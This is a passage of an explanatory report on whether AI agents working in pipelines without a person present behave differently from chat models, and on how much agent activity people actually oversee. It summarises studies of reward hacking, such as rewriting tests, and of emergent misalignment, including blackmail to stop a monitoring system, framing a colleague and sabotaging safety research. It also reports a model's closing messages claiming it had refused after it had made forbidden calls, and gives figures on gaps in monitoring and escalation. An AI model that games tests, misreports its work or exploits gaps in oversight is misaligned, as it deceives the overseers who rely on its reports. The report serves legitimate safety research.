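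Other rewards act directly on what a person would read. Kimi Team set a token limit for each type of task and penalised responses that exceeded it. This makes answers shorter, and a model can shorten them by cutting explanations. They also trained a judge to detect sentences that state facts without support in the preceding text, and added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Both should make a closing message more trustworthy, but neither would necessarily catch an omission. For example, "I have fixed it, and all tests pass" contains no unsupported statement, even if the subagent rewrote one of the tests.

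For creative writing and open questions, where no program can check the answer, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own replies against rubrics covering qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. People wrote some of the rubrics, and some of the preference data used to train the model as a judge came from existing collections, but the model ranked the replies itself. The team also kept updating the judge with results from tasks that software could check, so that it would make better subjective judgments too. Training to please people and training to pass tests are therefore harder to separate than they may seem.

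The safety training described in the same report resembles chat. It started with human-written prompts about violence, fraud, discrimination and similar risks. One model rewrote them as more elaborate attempts to get an unsafe response, such as role-play, and another judged whether each attempt had worked. This teaches the trained model how to answer a dangerous request, but it is less clear that it teaches a coding agent not to tamper with tests.

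Kimi K2 was still popular in conversation after all this agent training. On 17 July 2025, it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. Those votes show that people liked the model's replies, but not whether they would learn what they needed to know from its report on two hours of work.

### Whether anyone is there to ask

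A developer usually can't know whether a person will be present when its model acts, so it lets others help decide when the model should ask for approval. OpenAI lets programmers who build on GPT-5.4 write their own confirmation policies to suit the risk they will accept. Codex had three approval levels when GPT-5-Codex came out. The strictest let the agent only read files and required explicit approval for anything more, while the loosest let it read files anywhere and run commands with network access. The same model could therefore stop and ask a person in one product and carry on in another, with no difference in its training.

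In ChatGPT, where OpenAI expects a person to be present, GPT-5.4 outlines its plan at the start of a long task so that the user can redirect it before it finishes. OpenAI compares this to the way Codex begins its work. In a pipeline, the outline would go to a program, which could use it only if a programmer had decided how. The distinction between operators and users in Anthropic's constitution is similarly hard to apply in a pipeline, because the operator's program may be the only party that ever sends Claude a message.

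Some of OpenAI's customers set up work to run without them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini would no longer be available in Codex to people signed in through ChatGPT, and told them to update any "custom agents, and scheduled tasks" that used either model, according to OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes. The owner of a scheduled task might not check its output until something went wrong, and so might notice a change in the model's answers later than a chat user would.

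### Specialist models rejoin the general ones

The history of OpenAI's Codex line is evidence that agent-oriented models may not last as a separate class. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was the company's first main reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT, the API and Codex. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that there had been no GPT-5.3 Thinking model, only the Codex version, so the specialized line was ahead of the general one for a time.

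By OpenAI's own figures, the merged model is about as good at coding as the specialist model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It scored 57.7% against 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 75.1% against 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. On GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, it matched or beat the professionals 83.0% of the time, against 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer has less reason to maintain two models if one can do both jobs this well.

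OpenAI then retired its specialist models. *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026), a programmer's guide to the changes, gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5-Codex and the general GPT-5.5 as its replacement. GPT-5.3-Codex lasted longer. It became the default model for business customers of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, in May 2026, two months after OpenAI merged its abilities into GPT-5.4. OpenAI's retirement schedule ends API access to GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027 and lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as their respective replacements. OpenAI's *Models* recommends Luna for cost-sensitive, high-volume work, and its input price is half of nano's.

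General models may have become agent-oriented, so specialisation may not have been just a passing stage. In November 2026, OpenAI's *All models* described GPT-6 Sol as built for "complex coding and agentic workflows", and recommended the newer GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work as well as for "powering agents at scale". Such descriptions are weak evidence of how a model was trained, because a developer can change them without changing the model. For example, OpenAI called GPT-5 a general-purpose model in September 2025, to distinguish it from GPT-5-Codex, but by November 2026 listed it as a previous model "for coding and agentic tasks".

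Moonshot, by contrast, dropped the word "agentic" from its report's subtitle, which changed from "Open Agentic Intelligence" for Kimi K2 to "Open Frontier Intelligence" for *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026). Moonshot offers K3 on its website as well as through its coding product and API. K3 still had a great deal of agent training if the figure of 51 million sandboxes is right.

| Model | What the developer called it or advised | What the developer disclosed about its training | Where people could use it |
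|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Only for agentic coding | The kinds of engineering task, but not the rewards | Codex; later the API |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Coding, computer use and subagents | Nothing specific in the announcement | ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Sorting data and simple subagent work | Nothing specific in the announcement | The API only |
| GPT-5.4 | Professional work | That it includes GPT-5.3-Codex's coding abilities | ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
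| Kimi K2 | "Open Agentic Intelligence" | Tools, simulated users, tests, rewards and the training formula | Anyone could download and run it |
| Kimi K3 | "Open Frontier Intelligence" | Agent training in sandboxes, by codepointer's account | Moonshot's website, its work and coding products, and the API |

What developers have disclosed about training supports a narrower claim than their labels for the models do. Moonshot and OpenAI have both trained models extensively on agent tasks, but the models with the best evidence of such training also served people directly. OpenAI's nano is the closest to a model meant only for use by software, but the company's announcement gives almost no information about its training.

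Even after the merging, some differences remain between the models that people chat with and those that programs call. *All models* still lists separately the models that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and does not recommend for the API. The retirement policy groups chat versions with Codex versions as "specialized variants", which OpenAI may retire with three months' notice instead of six. In the 5.3 generation, ChatGPT's users had GPT-5.3 Instant while coding agents ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, so a fault that people noticed in one may not have been in the other.

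## Usage records: how much agent activity a person sees

Only usage records can show where AI models work and whether anyone is watching them, because announcements and technical reports describe only what developers built the models to do. Developers and the platforms that resell access to their models hold most of these records and publish only totals. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy comes closest to counting how often a person is involved.

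### A million tool calls

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. For each call, Claude read the context, including the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. It then estimated how complex the goal was, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible.

By these estimates, 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

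People were involved less often in more complex tasks. On tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls appeared to have a person involved, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It could not check the second reason on the API because it cannot measure how long someone has been using Claude there.

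The figures for human involvement are upper bounds because Claude's mistakes were mostly overcounts. When Anthropic checked the method on internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having nobody involved, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when nobody was. For example, a program may send Claude a user's message to moderate, but the user who wrote it isn't directing the agent. In the bug-fix example, the orchestrator's prompt to the repair subagent might also look as if a person had typed it. If Claude were wrong about one in five of the calls it classified as involving a person, the true figure would be about 58% instead of 73%.

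That upper bound covers only involvement that shows up in the request. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, showed no human involvement, but a customer's employee may have reviewed some of that work later, in software that Anthropic cannot see. A person who sets a task and approves one step also counts as involved, even if she never sees what the agent did in between. The share of agent work that people eventually check could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

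### Calls that cannot be joined into runs

Anthropic cannot reliably group API requests into sessions, so it counted individual tool calls, which makes the 73% hard to interpret. In 100 runs of 100 calls each, a person would be involved in 73% of the calls if people supervised 73 runs throughout and nobody supervised the other 27. The figure would be the same if a person were present for 73 calls in every run, but then no run would go entirely unsupervised.

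Long runs also count for more than short ones. Suppose a programmer watches one coding run of 900 calls while an unattended agent answers 100 customer emails in separate runs of three calls each. A person is involved in 75% of the calls but only about 1% of the runs. Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents work with many calls in sequence, such as software engineering, which is also relatively easy for people to test and review.

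The reassuring 0.8% figure for irreversible actions has the same problem. If these actions were spread evenly and independently, a run of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^100). They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, in which case most runs contain none and a few contain many. The sample can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

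Anthropic also believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests, so the study may overstate how often agents take dangerous actions outside of tests.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but the study covered only interactive ones, in which a person is at least nominally present. Its figures would exclude runs that another program starts and finishes, which are the most relevant to pipelines.

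By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

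Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so most interactive use still consisted of short exchanges.

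These figures may mean that people supervise less as they get used to the tool. A request for approval at least shows someone the proposed action, though studies of supervisors suggest that people often approve without reading. With auto-approval, actions can run without anyone looking at them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users do not intervene.

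Anthropic prefers the other reading, that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad action before it happens and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight depends on the user being able to intervene, and requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

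The reasons for interrupting only partly support this second reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns. Anthropic also concedes that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

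The curves also do not follow a typical user over time. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning, so ordinary users may not show the same rise in auto-approval.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct. But an intervention rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many turns went wrong. A user who interrupts 9 turns in 100 is supervising very well if those were the only faulty ones, but poorly if there were 30. Comparing how often users stop faulty turns with and without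 auto-approval would test this explanation better than average intervention rates do.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11% of its stops, it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping gives a user a chance to intervene without watching continuously, provided a person receives the question.

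### What "automated" means in other reports

Anthropic's Economic Index reports count a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. The September 2025 report classified 77% of businesses' API use as automated in this sense, against about 50% of use on Anthropic's chat site, Claude.ai. The 77% is not the share of API work that nobody reads, because a person who types "translate this document" and then reads the whole translation has also automated the task by this definition.

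API traffic also includes sessions with a person present. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) described coding as moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated work through the API. As The Decoder reported, Claude Code makes up a growing share of that API traffic, and many of its users are sitting at a terminal. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributed a sharp fall in the automated share of API use in the same edition to a change in how workflows were classified. A trend across these editions would partly reflect changes in Anthropic's definitions.

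The June edition has a more useful comparison, of people doing the same task in different products. Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork, a more accessible agent product. In Claude Code, the median session producing one contained a single human prompt. The chat user therefore had a dozen chances to notice a mistaken claim or an odd turn in the argument, while the Claude Code user may have seen only the finished article.

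Anthropic also rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with the Sonnet model alone. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, which makes it risky to infer how closely people supervise a model from its name alone.

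### Counting tokens instead of people

OpenRouter gives customers access to more than 300 models from different developers, so it can compare models in a way that Anthropic cannot. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the service. They had no access to the text, but they could see which model handled a request, how many tokens went in and out, and whether the model called a tool.

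The share of tokens in requests that ended with a tool call rose during 2025. In a sample that OpenRouter sorted by topic, programming grew from about 11% of tokens early in the year to over 50% near the end. The average input grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400. Programming requests, which often had more than 20,000 tokens of input, caused most of the growth in input. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop.

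This goes further than their evidence, which consists mostly of averages and shares of tokens. Because a harness resends the history with every call, agents use far more tokens than their number of tasks would suggest. If an agent's text grows by 1,000 tokens with each of 35 calls, the model receives 630,000 tokens in total, as many as in 630 questions of 1,000 tokens each. A small number of agent runs can therefore account for most of the tokens while most requests, or most users, are still conversational. Roleplay, in which people converse with invented characters, was one of the most popular uses on OpenRouter.

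Tool calls are also an imperfect sign that software, rather than a person, reads a model's output. A chatbot that searches the web for someone makes tool calls, while a model that sorts 10,000 product reviews for a program may make none.

Outsiders can count some of the results of agent activity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, by mid-2026 Claude Code was producing 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of the total. Anyone can inspect these commits, but the count does not show whether people have done so.

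### Thirty thousand agents at once

Human code review had already become the constraint on development inside Anthropic by September 2026, The Next Web reported. That month, the company reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic counted these agents itself, and the number measures the amount of activity on one platform, not how well people supervise it.

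Soni also reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If all of them came from that platform, each of the 30,000 agents made one about every 80 seconds on average, day and night. Software screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month.

A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to people. At five minutes each, one person could read all 50 in about four hours. If each took 34 hours, as a very long coding run could, the 50 would occupy more than 40 people full-time.

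Anthropic's staff see more than those 50 cases, because employees also supervise the agents they use. Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work, meaning, by Anthropic's definition, that it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. How much of the agent's work that person reads could vary widely. The low number of escalations is compatible with good or bad monitoring. Experts could find out which by reading a random sample of the other 99,950 flagged transcripts, and some unflagged ones, and counting the serious cases the system missed.

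Anthropic has proposed that developers measure how much agent activity they monitor, how long reviews take and how often they flag an agent's behaviour. These measures are meant to give the public a clearer view of AI development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined some of Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. The review concerned the speed of development, so it doesn't confirm the monitoring figures.

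### Whether any model works mainly for software

A dataset could show that software is a particular model's main user only if it covered that model's use across all products and separated people's requests from those that programs generate on their own. It would also need to record what happens to the results afterward to show that nobody reads them. None of the published records meets even the first requirement.

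| Records | What they count | Results by model | Evidence that a person is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter traffic | Tokens and tool calls on one platform | Yes | None directly |
| Anthropic, API sample | Single tool calls | Main results combine the Claude models | Claude's estimate from the context |
| Anthropic, June 2026 index | Conversations and sessions, by product | For some comparisons | The product, and human prompts per session for blog posts |
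| Mint, on Anthropic's internal agents | Agents and decisions inside one company | No | Cases escalated to people |

In OpenRouter's data, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is one plausible candidate for a model used mainly in agent pipelines. In the last weeks that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, it handled more tokens than any other reasoning model on the platform, even excluding free use at its launch. Its name and traffic suggest that much of its use was in coding agents. But a programmer could have been watching any of those sessions, and the data exclude use through other services. Most of the other models with heavy tool traffic were general ones that people also used for chat, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Claude Sonnet.

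Anthropic's June figures allow a more precise test for Opus, its more capable line of general models. Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. If there are r Claude Code sessions for every conversation in the other two products, Claude Code's share of Opus sessions across all three is

0.54r / (0.54r + 0.10)

This share exceeds one half when r is above about 0.19, or roughly one Claude Code session for every five conversations elsewhere. At one for every ten, the share is 35%. So Opus could already do most of its work in a coding agent, even though Anthropic sells it as a general model and offers it in chat. The calculation leaves out other companies' API use, and a person still typed at least one prompt in a typical Claude Code session.

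OpenAI's API-only GPT-5.4 nano looks like a stronger case, but other companies could still use it in chatbots. A developer could settle much of the matter by publishing the share of each model's runs that contained no human prompt after the first. Anthropic could already do this for Claude Code, but for the rest of its API traffic it would first have to link requests into runs. It has called for industry-wide research on ways to do this that protect customers' privacy.

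## Experiments comparing behaviour in conversation and in agent tasks

People form their impressions of a language model mostly by talking to it. If models behaved the same way in pipelines as in chat, chat users would provide some indirect oversight of pipelines, because any fault they noticed in conversation would also appear in runs that nobody watches. Researchers have tested whether behaviour is the same by giving one model similar requests in both settings.

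A model may behave differently as an agent than in conversation for three reasons. The task may allow actions, such as rewriting a test, that a request for career advice does not. The harness adds tools, standing instructions and a required output format, any of which may affect behaviour. The model may also respond to signs that no human is present. This last cause would matter most for oversight, because faults would then be more frequent when people are absent, as well as harder to notice. Most experiments change at least two of the three at once.

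### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, defines *reward hacking* as earning a high reward by exploiting the environment or the evaluation instead of doing the task. One example would be rewriting the invoice test to earn a pass during training. Xiaomi's developers saw a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. In some cases, an agent downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of working out a repair from the bug report.

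In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in this way. They told a pretrained model about certain hacks, through specially written training documents or hints in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the hacks worked on them. The model learned to hack, and in tests unrelated to coding rewards it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

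The Anthropic team then gave the model ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts and rewarded the replies that people would prefer. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks. Someone who judged the model by talking to it would have concluded that the safety training had worked. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as an early example of misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

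Three remedies worked: preventing the model from hacking, using a wider variety of prompts in the safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. With inoculation, the model still learns to hack, but not as a form of disobedience, and the broader misbehaviour mostly does not develop. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation as the most reliable of the three, and Dubiński and colleagues write that Anthropic has used it in production training.

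The agentic tests differed from the chat tests in both task and harness, so it is unclear which caused the gap in results. The success of more varied safety training suggests that the original training had covered too few kinds of prompt. If so, the model's good behaviour had not carried over to prompts unlike those in its safety training, which could happen whether or not it believed that people were absent. The researchers also gave the model knowledge of the hacks and picked tasks where the hacks worked, so the experiment shows what can happen in training but not how often.

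### Replications with open models

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's training tasks and Claude's parameters are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, and describe the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming-contest problems with three built-in loopholes.

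The results can be separated by type of test. Two tests ask the model questions, as a person might in chat, and the other two put it in an invented company where it can act. In the monitoring scenario, the model learns that the company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In the colleague scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading.

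| Model, and how it learned of the loopholes | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Monitoring scenario | Colleague scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and hints, second run | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, documents and hints, second run | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

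These are rates of misaligned responses in some of the runs in which the model learned to hack. The alignment questions would have missed most of Olmo 7B's misaligned behaviour, which fits Anthropic's finding. The monitoring scenario would have missed it too, because the model did no worse there than on the questions. If the agentic setting itself were the cause, the rates in the two agentic scenarios should rise together. They don't, so the particular task seems to matter a great deal.

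Golechha and colleagues stress that the misalignment was inconsistent across models and runs, although models that learned from documents and then hacked framed the colleague significantly more often than models trained without loopholes. The researchers added no safety training in chat after the reinforcement learning, so they could not test whether such training hides a problem.

Jose and Stastny, working with Redwood Research, replicated the original effect more firmly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating, and repeated the training five times. As the model learned to hack, its misalignment score rose. The score averaged ten measures, including the two scenarios above and conversations run by an automated auditor. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Inoculation and closing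 the loopholes each kept the score close to that of models that hadn't learned to hack. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so its effectiveness may depend on the model or the training tasks.

Their main experiment is more relevant to what people can learn from conversation with a model. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This appeared to work in conversation, where the model spoke favourably about reward hacking, defended the view in debates and approved of its own hacked solutions. Yet after it learned to hack, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Questioning the model had shown that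 it could state the new belief, but not how later training would change the model.

### A change of format alone

Dubiński and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of one feature of a harness. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, then asked it questions such as how to make money quickly. Under the usual chat conditions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a standing instruction told the model to fill in a code template and write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

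Both conditions used the same questions, and the instruction did not imply that a program, rather than a person, would read the answer. The template probably affected the answers because it resembled the insecure code in the training data. Harnesses often require structured output, so a model could behave differently in a pipeline just because the format resembles part of its training data. Another of the experiments used a topic as the cue. Models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous gave misaligned answers to questions about fishing trips and the maritime industry, but not to the ordinary versions of the same questions.

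The order of training made a large difference. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, as a developer might when repairing a faulty model, only 0.41% of its answers under the coding instruction were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate without the instruction. So chat-style training can remove most of the fault but leave a little of it in conditions that chat tests do not cover. Neither experiment gave the model tools or a real job, and the misaligned answers were alarming opinions and advice rather than actions.

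They also found that inoculation can fail when the prompt used in training reappears. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to give false answers under an inoculation prompt behaved well without the prompt, but gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with it. The training examples came from the model itself, which brings the set-up closer to reinforcement learning. With examples from another model, the rate was 21.6%. A developer who uses inoculation would therefore need to test the model with instructions like the ones it saw in training.

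### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

Refusals are easier to compare across settings than general good behaviour. The early evidence came from chat models connected to a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, but 74% when the model controlled a browser and received the request directly. In another study it covers, a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, though the underlying model had refused all of them in chat. These systems are now old, and developers have since trained models much more heavily for tool use.

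In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five open models, none newer than 2025. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had a chat version, a version with tools and a version with tools and added pressure. A program then checked every tool call against fixed rules, such as those against requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

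When given tools, models made an unsafe call in 10% to 52% of cases where they had refused the request in chat. That range alone doesn't show whether a chat refusal predicted how a model would behave with tools. A better test is to compare it with the rates for requests the models had not refused in chat, which can be calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat, of 384 | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
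|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 289 | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to make unsafe calls on requests they refused in chat. For Llama and Gemma, the risk was about half as high on those requests, but for Qwen it was only slightly lower. Chat behaviour is therefore some evidence about agent behaviour, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model. Comparing models by their chat refusal rates would be less useful, because Qwen and Llama both refused about three quarters of the requests, yet Qwen made unsafe calls nearly twice as often.

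The low figure for Command R also does not necessarily mean that the model was safe. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, so it may have been bad at using them.

To find an explanation, Gupta and colleagues measured an internal signal that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. The weakened signal is at most part of the cause, because restoring it to its chat level eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. In Gemma it eliminated 90%, but nearly always because the model stopped calling tools at all.

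The prompts with tools also named the tools and asked the model to use them, so the wording of the task changed along with the harness. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The experiment did not test the apparent presence of a person.

### Standing instructions and the closing message

Cartagena and Teixeira used stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They isolated part of the harness by keeping the model, the request and the tools the same and changing only a few sentences at the end of the standing instructions. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs with a sentence encouraging tool use, 31% with no addition, and 73% with a reminder to check authorisation. Claude avoided them in 74%, 80% and 95% of runs, respectively.

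A developer could test a model carefully and report a good result, but a company running the model in a pipeline could get a much worse result by adding a sentence about using every available tool. This could happen even if the model has no belief about whether a human is watching.

Claude's lead came largely from not making tool calls. Without any addition to the instructions, it made none in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Among runs that did contain a tool call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. An agent that does nothing is useless in a pipeline, so its operator would probably change the instructions until it acted, and might lose much of the safety by doing so. However, the scoring was strict, because in most of the fields tested, any call to a tool that could reach sensitive data counted as forbidden.

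Cartagena and Teixeira compared what a model wrote with what it did in the same run, not in a separate chat, so their study is especially relevant to a user who sees only the last message, like the manager in the invoice example. When GPT-5.2 had instructions encouraging tool use, it ended 266 runs with a refusal that exposed no private data, but it had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Someone who read only the closing messages of those 211 runs would have wrongly believed that the model had declined to act. Under the same instructions, Claude had made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs it ended with such a refusal.

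The researchers also recorded tool calls silently and found no significant change in behaviour. This doesn't show whether models act differently when they know someone is watching, because the models had no way to tell. In a separate condition, software blocked forbidden calls. The models kept attempting them at about the same rate, but the block greatly reduced how much private data appeared in their replies, which is useful for operators.

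### Telling the model who is on the other side

Only one of these studies, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), changes who the agent appears to be dealing with and keeps the task the same. It adapts a classic psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. The researchers put 64 simulated agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, and a better result for one always meant a worse result for the other.

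When the agents believed that everyone was an agent, they gave more to their own group than to the other under all three sets of payoffs. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and the choices moved back towards an even split. Wang and colleagues infer that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, but apply it only if they recognise the other party as human.

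This is direct evidence that a model's belief about its counterpart can change what it does. It may give some reason for concern about pipelines, where a subagent receives its instructions from an orchestrator and may see no sign that a customer or job applicant will bear the consequences. But the people in this experiment received points, whereas in most pipelines the open question is whether a person will read the work. A model could treat human recipients fairly without behaving any better when a person will read its work. The reported tests also compare choices within each setting, and a significant bias in one setting but not the other is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct test between the two.

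A suitable experiment would keep the model, job, tools and harness the same and vary one sentence, which says whether a person, a program or another agent will read the result. If the rate of unsafe actions were 10% with a human reader and 15% with a program, about 700 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on nearly 17,500 short runs, so at the same price three groups of 700 would cost less than $20. Longer and more realistic jobs would cost more, but a developer could easily afford them.

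Such a result would still need careful interpretation, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Telling it that no one will read its work might make it suspect that researchers are watching, and it would then behave well because of that suspicion. Golechha and colleagues report evaluation awareness caused by the prompt itself in their replication.

### From laboratory tasks to deployed pipelines

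The refusal experiments measure how often a model acts on a harmful request, but the public also needs to know how often such requests arrive. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the model acted on half of the harmful ones, it would take one unsafe action per 20,000 requests. A pipeline that sorts invoices may never receive a harmful request, while one that reads emails from strangers may receive many, so the laboratory results alone cannot show how often either pipeline would act unsafely.

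The experimental runs were also short. Gupta and colleagues scored the calls a model proposed without carrying them out, and runs in Cartagena and Teixeira's study averaged one to three requests to the model, compared with 120 in the invoice repair. None of the refusal studies shows whether a model that would refuse a person also refuses an orchestrator that passes on one harmless-looking part of the same request. The reward hacking experiments, by contrast, may overstate the risk, because the researchers deliberately produced the fault they wanted to study. Real pipelines may also have permission checks that stop an unsafe call before it does any harm.

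Test suites for agents now measure some of this behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira list several, including AgentHarm, which scores both refusals and completed harm, and Agent-SafetyBench, which has 349 simulated environments. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model to invent situations over many turns and another to score the model being tested. Jose and Stastny used 101 of its 173 starting scenarios. Developers can therefore no longer justify relying only on chat tests by saying that there are no alternatives.

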